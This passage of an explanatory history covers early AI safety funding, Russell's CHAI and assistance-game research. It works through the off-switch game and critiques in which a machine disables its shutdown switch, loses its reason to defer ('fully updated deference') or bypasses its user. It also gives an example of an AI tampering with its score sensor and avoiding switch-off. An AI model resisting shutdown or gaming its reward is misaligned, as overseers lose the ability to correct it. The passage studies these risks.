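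FLI's call for proposals drew nearly 300 applications, for about $105 million in total. Musk had capped the first round at $6 million, spread evenly over three years. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that Open Philanthropy, which then shared staff with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, added $1,186,000 because its staff thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The even split also made it almost impossible to spend the full $6 million if any projects lasted only one or two years.

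FLI has published different totals for the grants. Its annual report gives $7.1 million, close to what the two donors had made available. Its current page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The 37 amounts listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. Of this, 32 research projects received about $4.76 million, and four conferences and courses received about $449,000. The remaining $1.5 million went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy. Spread over three years, the total was about $2.2 million a year, more than MIRI and FHI together spent on AI safety in 2014.

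Three of the recipients show how varied the results were.

**Stuart Russell** received $342,727, the largest grant for a research project, to study how machines could learn human values. The grant helped pay for a 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine and a person work towards a goal that only the person knows at the start. That model became a core part of the work at the centre he founded in Berkeley the same year.

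Katja Grace received $49,310 for AI Impacts. She expected the money, with a small grant from FHI, to pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace, 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). In 2016 she and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers about the future of their field. On average, the 352 who answered gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years.

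Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, received $88,050 for a summer school in reasoning for talented students. The programme also supported a workshop he ran at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings. The workshop presented safety research to people who would not have visited LessWrong.

By the spring of 2017, FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers by the grantees and 87 workshops they organised or attended. These totals are weak evidence of quality. Open Philanthropy, which had funded FLI, worried in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) that some academics had applied the label "safety research" to work they would have done anyway. It was also surprised that many of the budgets were so small, averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

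The grants funded fewer deep learning projects than the field's importance warranted. One possible reason, according to GiveWell, is that some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew after FLI told finalists that proposals under $100,000 stood a better chance. So although the leaders of deep learning had signed the letter, the grants did less to bring their colleagues into safety research.

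### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI held a second conference, at Asilomar on the Californian coast, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975. FLI wanted this one to produce a statement of principles. Beforehand, the organisers collected proposals from reports by governments, companies and academics, and asked participants to comment on a draft. At the conference, small groups revised individual principles, and the participants then voted on them. FLI kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported.

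Five of the principles concern research, thirteen concern ethics and values, and five concern the longer term. They go further than the 2015 letter. One says that people must plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and another asks rival developers to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety. The 90 per cent rule also favoured less specific statements. For example, the participants had no consensus on how capable AI might become, so they agreed to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits. FLI had invited the voters, so the vote shows agreement among its invitees rather than across the profession.

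California's legislature endorsed all 23 principles in a nonbinding 2018 resolution. The same year, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues combined them with five other sets of principles into an ethical framework for AI in Europe. FLI quoted them in its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In 2025, FLI went further and asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it.

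### What would have happened without the meeting?

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argues that AI researchers and their allies had changed institutions by organising, and calls the Puerto Rico conference "a landmark event". He gives two reasons for their success. First, they were an epistemic community with recognised expertise and access to decision-makers, and they got involved before the terms of the debate had settled. He thinks the activism of 2015 shaped those terms, which governments later adopted in national ethics principles and strategies. Second, AI workers were hard to replace, so their employers had to listen.

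His evidence is best for the second reason. In April 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a public letter against Project Maven, the company's contract with the Pentagon, and in June Google gave way and said it would not renew the contract. For Puerto Rico, Belfield offers mostly a sequence of events: a conference, an open letter, and then a list of new research groups. The first group on the list, a workshop on fairness in machine learning, dates from December 2014, before the conference. Belfield also works at the Cambridge centre that helped FLI organise the conference. In his paper he surveys activism and tries to explain it, but does not consider what would have happened otherwise.

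Some of what followed probably would have happened anyway. Stanford had already announced a hundred-year study of AI, the AAAI had set up a committee on AI's impact and ethics, and Musk was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre. Musk and Sutskever both went to Puerto Rico and helped to found OpenAI that December, but their attendance is weak evidence that the meeting led to OpenAI's founding.

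Open Philanthropy tried to judge which projects depended on the grants. It thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising and unlikely to have gone ahead without the programme. It also thought that at least some of the six policy and strategy projects would have happened anyway, and that eight projects by people in the effective altruism community were somewhat likely to have happened in a similar form. These are rough guesses by people with a stake in the answer. Daniel Dewey, who made many of them, had co-written the research priorities and helped FLI run the programme before he joined Open Philanthropy. FLI's staff also reviewed the assessment before publication.

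The letter's influence on government funding is easier to trace. A programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy also suspected a link between the letter and a Pentagon programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence.

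Without the meeting, academics would probably still have received money for AI safety within a few years. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015 and could have funded them. But it would have had to approach professors one by one, without a letter signed by the president of the AAAI and the founders of DeepMind to show the subject was respectable.

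## The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the goal of provably beneficial AI

Stuart Russell had the standing in computer science that FLI's founders lacked. He had taught at the University of California, Berkeley, since 1986. He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), by asking what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. In May 2014 he published a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek, warning readers not to dismiss superintelligent machines as science fiction.

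In August 2016 Berkeley launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), headed by Russell. CHAI's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) announced on 29 August that Open Philanthropy was giving $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy wanted AI safety to be based at a leading university. Russell's fellow investigators at Berkeley included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who worked on robots that learn from people, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at the University of Michigan.

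Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a centre without substantial new money. Besides his FLI grant, he had roughly $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust, spread over ten years, and most of it was already committed. He estimated that the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, so a grant averaging $1.1 million a year left plenty of room for other donors. Open Philanthropy estimated a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation.

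Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists two later grants to the center. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records $11,955,246 over five years. Together with the first grant, they total about $17.7 million.

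### What is wrong with a fixed objective

Russell thinks AI researchers have been solving the wrong problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine chooses the actions it expects to achieve it. This works for chess, where the rules define winning. Outside such games, he argues, people can seldom write down an objective completely and correctly. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Social media software told to maximise clicks may shift users towards more extreme and predictable tastes, because predictable people are easier to get clicks from.

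A more capable machine makes this worse, because it finds more extreme ways to achieve the objective and, as Omohundro had argued, has a reason to resist correction. Russell's usual example is a robot that has no survival instinct and is told only to fetch coffee. It still has a reason to avoid being switched off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

In a 2019 talk, Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, set out the definition that he wanted to replace. Under it, a machine, like a person, counts as intelligent if what it does is likely to achieve its own goals. He proposed to aim instead for beneficial machines, whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. His book *Human Compatible*, published the same year, gives three principles for designing them:

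1. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

Russell intended these principles as guidance for researchers, not as laws for a robot to look up and obey. By "preferences" he means everything a person cares about across whole possible futures, including what happens to other people. "Behaviour" includes speech, writing and doing nothing. The second principle departs furthest from the standard model because it deliberately leaves the machine uncertain about its objective, which designers had always tried to specify.

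Russell used the phrase "provably beneficial" in the titles of two talks in January 2017, *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) and *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017). In a paper published the same year, *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he traced how AI researchers had come to agree on the standard model, and he called for a different one. In 2020 he told a United Nations conference that existing frameworks could not yet make AI good, according to the International Telecommunication Union's article *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?* CHAI now describes itself as "devoted to re-founding AI on provably beneficial principles", and says that nobody knows how to turn "be good for humanity" into an optimisation problem.

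### Inverse reinforcement learning

If nobody can write down the objective, the machine has to learn it. Russell had proposed a method for this in 1998, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. If a commuter drives past a cheap car park every morning to use an expensive one beside her office, an IRL program might infer that a shorter walk is worth more to her than the difference in price.

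It might also be wrong, since she may simply think that the cheap car park is unsafe. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a version of this for two possible goals. Suppose a guest can choose tea or coffee, and the machine thinks it equally likely that she wants tea in particular or that any hot drink will do. She takes tea. A guest who wants tea always does so, and a guest who doesn't mind does so half the time, so the machine's confidence that she wants tea in particular rises to

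0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

That single choice cannot raise it any further, however rational she is.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two other flaws in using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to align a machine. First, a robot that learns a person's reward function and adopts it as its own will want coffee for itself in the morning, when it should want the person to have coffee. This is easy to fix by making the robot's goal to maximize the person's reward. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if nobody were watching. Someone who quickly makes a cup of coffee is a poor teacher. A good teacher would slow down, show where the spare beans are and explain what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate.

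### The assistance game

To allow for teaching, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the observer and the observed with two players on the same side. They called the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL. Later researchers mostly use the broader term "assistance game". A CIRL game has the following parts:

- a set of world states *S*;
- a set of actions for the human, *A*ᴴ, and another for the robot, *A*ᴿ;
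- a rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ) that gives the probability of each next state;
- a set Θ of possible values of θ, which represents what the human wants;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), the same for both players;
- a probability distribution *P*₀ over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

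At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ, and only the human learns θ. On every turn both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Their common aim is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ),

which is the total reward over all turns *t*. The robot therefore tries to maximise a quantity that it cannot calculate for certain. It does better if it finds out more about θ, and so does the human, so both have a reason to communicate even though nobody programmed them to.

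The paper proves that the human can do better than act as a pure expert. In its example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot would infer that θ is between 0 and 0.5, take the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own work is worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own work and gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the best joint strategy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly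 0.45 and 0.55.

The paper also tested teaching in a simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid with good and bad areas, and the robot then had to find its own way. In the expert demonstration, the human went straight to the best spot and stayed there. In the instructive one, the human visited several good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, robots that saw the instructive demonstration chose better routes than those that saw the expert one. The result shows that the mathematics works as intended, but real people may not teach this way.

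Another theorem shows that a CIRL game can be converted into a problem for one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state, because θ is the only private information. This makes the game easier to solve, since finding the best joint strategy for two players with different information can take an astronomical amount of time. The converted problem has |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states, and the robot can ignore the history of play as long as it tracks its current beliefs about θ. The problem is still hard, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by a further exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational.

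Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended by saying that people should "design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but none of their theorems proves such convergence. They calculated the best that two players could do with perfect coordination, and acknowledged that nobody can program the human player.

### The off-switch game

The best-known result of this research concerns the shutdown problem that MIRI and FHI had posed in 2015. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers a robot that can take an action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to maximise value to the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her. Switching off is worth 0.

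Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If the human knows which is true and decides correctly, the expected values are:

- **Act at once:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Wait for her decision:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is worth more because she blocks the action only when it would hurt her. A switch that went off at random would not make waiting better. If lightning triggered it with probability *p*, waiting would be worth (1 − *p*) × 4, which is never more than 4. In the MIRI and FHI model, a button press likewise gave the machine no information about its goal, so the best result was indifference.

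In general, let *U* be the action's value. With a perfectly rational human, the robot's gain from waiting over its next best choice is the smaller of two numbers. The first, E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), is what the robot would lose by switching itself off instead of waiting. The second, E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0), is what it would lose by acting at once. Here they are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could have either positive or negative value.

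People make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever case is true, waiting is worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*.

This exceeds 4 only if *e* is below 1/3. A robot that expects her to be wrong more often than that will disable the switch because it believes that is better for her. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery. Nobody would want the car to obey an off switch the toddler could reach.

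A robot that is certain of its goal gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision. If it is sure that an action is worth +10, acting at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the probability that the human errs, so waiting is worse unless the human is perfect. Near-certainty has almost the same effect. With probability 0.99 of +10 and 0.01 of −20, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot waits only for someone who errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also found, in a model with imperfectly rational humans, that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want.

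The paper uses a more realistic kind of error, in which the human gets important decisions right more often than trivial ones. She lets an action of value *U* proceed with probability π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β is 0 for a perfectly rational person and grows as her choices become more random. If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

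Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| P(*C*).

Here π′ measures how sharply her approval rises with the value of the action, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows when the robot is more uncertain and she is more discerning. The second is the loss from being overruled at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

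Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty about what its owner wants matches the evidence. Making it as uncertain as possible fails because a robot that ignores good evidence keeps asking permission for the wrong things. The more options the robot has, the more usefulness its designers must give up to keep it equally willing to wait for permission.

### What "provably" covers

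These proofs are about mathematical models of machines. Nobody has proved that any AI system in use is beneficial. The off-switch theorem says that waiting is at least as good on average as acting alone, under these assumptions:

1. The machine's only aim is to maximise the value of the outcome to the human.
2. Its starting beliefs do not rule out what she actually wants, and it updates them correctly.
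3. She makes good enough decisions.
4. She knows everything relevant that the machine knows.
5. Asking her costs nothing.
6. The machine correctly works out which choice is best.

The theorem also guarantees benefit only on average. In the example, a human who errs 10 per cent of the time still lets a harmful action through in 2 per cent of cases. Nor does the theorem guarantee human control, because a beneficial machine would override a human who is unreliable enough.

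Some of the assumptions are easy to relax. If asking subtracts *c* points, it is worth 8 − *c* in the original example, so the robot asks only when *c* is below 4. The near-certain robot asks a perfect judge only when *c* is below 0.2. The first assumption is much harder to guarantee, because a modern language model gets its behaviour from training, and no one knows how to inspect it and prove that it has only the aim its designers intended.

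CHAI has also used the phrase "provably beneficial" in a broader sense. Russell (2023) writes in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* that it must be possible to prove that an AI system will work in both expected and unexpected situations, and that seeming to work is not enough. This is closer to what engineers mean by verification, and the assistance-game theorems do not provide such a proof. In October 2022 the centre brought 51 people to Berkeley, including specialists in formal methods and control theory, to draft a research agenda for such systems. A British government programme later pursued the same goal with far more money.

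### Wrong beliefs and fully updated deference

Ryan Carey objects that an off switch matters most when the designers have made a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), which MIRI supported, describes a robot whose programmers may have typed a plus sign instead of a minus. One action is actually worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The typing error happens 10 per cent of the time and makes the robot believe that the action is worth 2 + 52θ.

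The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ, as Russell's second principle requires. But it now expects the action to be worth either 2 or 54, and both are better than the safe alternative or switching off, so nothing the human tells it about θ can change its choice. In the 5 per cent of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, she loses 50 from the action, which lowers her expected score by 2.5. She cannot recover this loss, since nothing in the game is worth more than 2.

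A robot with a hard-wired rule to shut down on command does better. She can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which is worth 1 if the robot works properly and 0 if it does not, or 0.9 on average. This protection disappears if the robot can avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey therefore wanted a small shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within the CIRL framework, so he argued for adding to assistance games rather than abandoning them.

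Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made a related argument, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. In an assistance game, a machine consults people because it expects to learn from them. If it can also learn their preferences by reading everything they have written or by studying their brains, at some point it will learn nothing new from a person's objection and lose its reason to obey a shutdown order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem, writing that a robot with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and only then decide whether to act.

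Defenders of assistance games have two replies. First, if a machine has really learned what people want, it will do what they want, and they lose little when it stops asking. Second, if the designers give every possible set of preferences at least a small probability, the machine can never rule out the true set, so evidence can keep correcting it. Carey had already partly answered the second reply. Reasoning over every possible world and set of values takes too much computation, so designers will have to use shortcuts, which can leave out the true world or values.

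Russell disagrees with Carey and Yudkowsky about the purpose of an off switch. In Russell's models, people use the switch to give a properly working machine information it lacks. Carey and Yudkowsky want the switch to work on a faulty machine. The theorems are convincing about the first use but offer little help with the second.

### When the machine knows more than the human

The original game also assumes that the human can see what the machine sees. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, written at CHAI with Russell as a co-author, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows only whether the code is of the older or the newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code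 has these values:

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. She expects a payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 overall.

They can do better if the assistant runs older code without asking and consults her only about newer code. Running the older code yields (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When asked about newer code, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which yields 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, so the best assistant sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her interests completely.

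Giving the user more information may not make the assistant defer to her more often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asked when the user knew only the first digit of her version number. When she knew the full number, it stopped asking about one type of code. This happened because asking is a signal, and a better-informed user can make use of a more selective signal, which the assistant can send only by not asking in other cases. If the assistant can tell her everything it knows, it can always defer without loss, but letting it send one more message can make it defer less.

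The assistant that bypasses the user gets her a better result, but Garber and colleagues argue that a machine that avoids shutdown to earn higher payoffs is still a worry, because the payoffs in a model may leave out things that people care about. They built their small examples to prove a point and leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics object to Russell's first principle on the grounds that people smoke, give in to threats and want things they regret getting. People's preferences also change, and a machine could easily satisfy people by changing what they want. CHAI's researchers have worked on this last problem. In 2022, Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan published a method for estimating how far a recommender system shifts its users' preferences and penalising it for doing so.

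A further difficulty is that the basic assistance game has only one human, and a machine that serves one person perfectly may harm others. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, argue that AI safety researchers turn a social question into a technical one when they treat alignment as inferring a reward function. In their view, this research inherits old controversies from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and two colleagues went further and argued that preferences are the wrong target. They proposed that an AI system follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on, much as a doctor follows the standards of medicine rather than each patient's wishes.

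Russell discusses many of these problems in *Human Compatible*. He does not want a machine to assume that every choice shows what a person wants, since a chess player who blunders does not want to lose. Where people's interests conflict, he leans towards counting everyone's preferences equally, and he follows the economist John Harsanyi in giving no weight to a wish to see others suffer. Many people reject this position in moral philosophy, and no theorem about assistance games can settle it. His definition of preferences is broad enough to cover nearly everything a critic could accuse him of omitting, but this includes preferences that are hard to infer, because someone's behaviour today contains little evidence about what she would want in a world that nobody has seen.

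### AssistanceZero

For almost ten years, researchers solved only small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals, such as which gemstones to collect. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley paper whose authors include Russell and Dragan, used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular house from a plan, and an assistant that cannot see the plan can place and break blocks. The space is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, with ten block types including air, so there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Both players gain one point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change.

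PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, failed to train a useful assistant. The assistant did not know the plan and lost points for most of its early guesses, so it learned to do almost nothing. The best version built 7 per cent of the house. One adjustment the researchers tried was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from working so that it could place the blocks instead.

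AssistanceZero separates predicting the person's plan from deciding what to do. Its neural network estimates which block the person wants in each position and what she will do next. It also estimates which moves are promising and how many points to expect. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, then uses these estimates to try out sequences of moves before choosing one. Paired with the same simulated person as PPO, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced her work from 200 actions to 158.

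The simulated person had to resemble a real one, so the researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, with an expert player helping in half of them. A program that only imitated these recordings built too slowly, finishing about 70 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, while real people finished 95 per cent. Programs that maximised points built far too fast. A mixture of imitation and planning came close to the human pace, and the researchers used it to train the final assistant.

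They then compared that assistant with two that they trained more like today's commercial products. One predicts what the person will do next and does it for her, as a coding autocomplete tool does. The other starts from the same predictions and also learns to imitate the expert helper, which corresponds to an early stage of training a chatbot. The results with the simulated person were:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
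|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, real people built the same house with different helpers and rated each helper from 1 to 5. AssistanceZero scored 3.1, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the others itself.

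This is good evidence that assistance games can work on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they beat the way companies train chatbots. The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with an expert, far less data than any company would use. The comparison also left out the later stage of chatbot training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the researchers could not easily apply it to the game. A Minecraft house has an exact plan, which Russell says people lack in real life. The theorems do not cover the finished assistant, because its network only approximates the best strategy.

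Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how to train a language model in this way. One model would play a user with a task, and the assistant would have to find out over several messages what the user wanted. Another model that knew the task would judge the result, so an assistant that fooled the user would still score poorly, and one that asked a useful question would score better. The researchers say that assistance games are still a poorly studied way to train assistants.

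### The centre's influence

CHAI has had more effect through its people. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rohin Shah, who argued during his doctorate that assistance games improve on learning a reward function first and acting on it later, joined DeepMind's safety team. Dragan went to Google DeepMind to lead its work on safety and alignment. The centre's progress report lists four people who completed doctorates in the year to April 2023: Michael Dennis, who went to DeepMind; Andrea Bajcsy, who went to Carnegie Mellon University; Paria Rashidinejad, who went to another Berkeley laboratory; and Adam Gleave, who went to FAR.AI, a safety research organisation.

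Much of their research covered subjects other than assistance games. The 32 student papers listed in the same report included work on recommender systems and cooperation between several agents. In one of the best known, Gleave, Russell and colleagues showed that a simple strategy could beat Go programs that play better than any human, although it would not fool a human opponent. Russell uses the result as evidence that deep learning systems can fail unpredictably even at tasks they seem to have mastered.

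CHAI remains part of Berkeley's computer science department and still gives policy advice. Its five-year grant from 2021 ends around 2026. Its founding idea has had less success than its graduates. Leading companies still train their models with methods that Russell wanted the field to replace.

Russell became one of the best-known advocates of regulating AI. He gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, four radio talks that covered autonomous weapons, the future of work and the control of superintelligent machines. In the first five months of 2023 he attended meetings at the Foreign Office and 10 Downing Street and met the staff of several American senators. According to the progress report, he was "instrumental" in having recommender systems classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. A draft of the act did class them that way, but the final law's list of high-risk systems does not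 include them.

In July 2023 Russell testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He asked for a new regulator, a right to know whether one is dealing with a machine, and a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people. He also wanted a mandatory off switch for any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. He went on to lead the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, just before a summit of governments there. The association tries to bring together researchers on AI safety and AI ethics, who had worked separately for much of the previous decade.

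## Open Philanthropy's money and the routes into the field

Open Philanthropy helped launch the Berkeley centre, added money to FLI's grants and became FHI's largest donor. It later paid for many of the programmes that bring newcomers into AI safety. Most of its money came from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

### From malaria nets to AI

In 2007 two hedge-fund analysts, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell to find the charities that do the most good for each dollar. Tuna and Moskovitz wanted similar advice on giving away billions, so their foundation, Good Ventures, began working with GiveWell. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership and became independent in June 2017. GiveWell recommended charities with strong evidence behind them, such as those that hand out malaria nets. Open Philanthropy also practised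 what Karnofsky called "hits-based giving", in which most grants may fail as long as a few succeed on a very large scale.

Karnofsky was slow to accept the case for AI safety. In 2012 he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute, explaining why he would not recommend it to donors. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a September 2016 press article, gives FLI part of the credit for persuading him. In May 2016, fourteen months after Open Philanthropy made AI a priority, he announced that it would spend more of its senior staff's time on AI that year than on any other cause.

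Karnofsky's case was about "transformative AI", which he defined in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He then judged the cause by three criteria in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

**Importance.** He thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Terrorists or dictators might misuse it, or it might cause an accident. In one of his examples, a program that learns to win points in video games becomes clever enough to tamper with the sensor that reports its score, and then avoids being switched off. He thought a global catastrophe of this kind was fairly unlikely, because he expected people to take precautions. But he still ranked AI above the American policy causes Open Philanthropy had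 considered, because the stakes were so high.

AI safety was neglected. Many people worked on AI, but few worked on its dangers, and those few had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk was the only other private donor on a scale similar to Open Philanthropy's, and he was turning his attention to OpenAI.

**Tractability** had been Karnofsky's biggest doubt. He had thought that transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that research on such a distant technology "could easily be futile". He changed his mind partly because he now thought it might arrive within 20 years, in which case the methods then in use could still be relevant. Researchers had also shown him technical problems that they could start on straight away. Even if that research came to nothing, a funder could increase the number of capable people thinking about the risks.

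80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, writes the same kind of test as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar).

The factors are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Neglectedness is the easiest to calculate. In 2015 the field spent about $3.3 million, so another $1 million would have increased its resources by 30 per cent. If the field spent $100 million a year, the same $1 million would add 1 per cent and, with the other factors unchanged, do one-thirtieth as much good.

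No one could measure the middle factor, though, so the product was unreliable too. A problem may also be neglected because most experts think it is imaginary or hopeless. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, admits part of this difficulty. It says that formal calculations are less useful for goals such as lowering the risk of a global catastrophe, so it relies more on ranking and qualitative judgement (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The test is a reasonable way to choose where to look for grants, but it can't show that a particular grant did any good.

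### The reasons for backing Berkeley

Open Philanthropy applied the test to its 2016 grant to the Berkeley centre. It considered the centre neglected because it knew of no other donor likely to give it substantial money soon. Stuart Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but competition was stiff and a decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy made its grant without waiting for the result.

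Open Philanthropy's reasons for considering the work tractable were mostly about people. A centre would give curious researchers somewhere to learn about AI safety and let committed ones spend more time on it. Five years of guaranteed money would help Russell recruit. Open Philanthropy was also studying how donors had built earlier academic fields, and its impression was that successful donors had very often paid for new university centres. It knew of no equally senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks as Russell.

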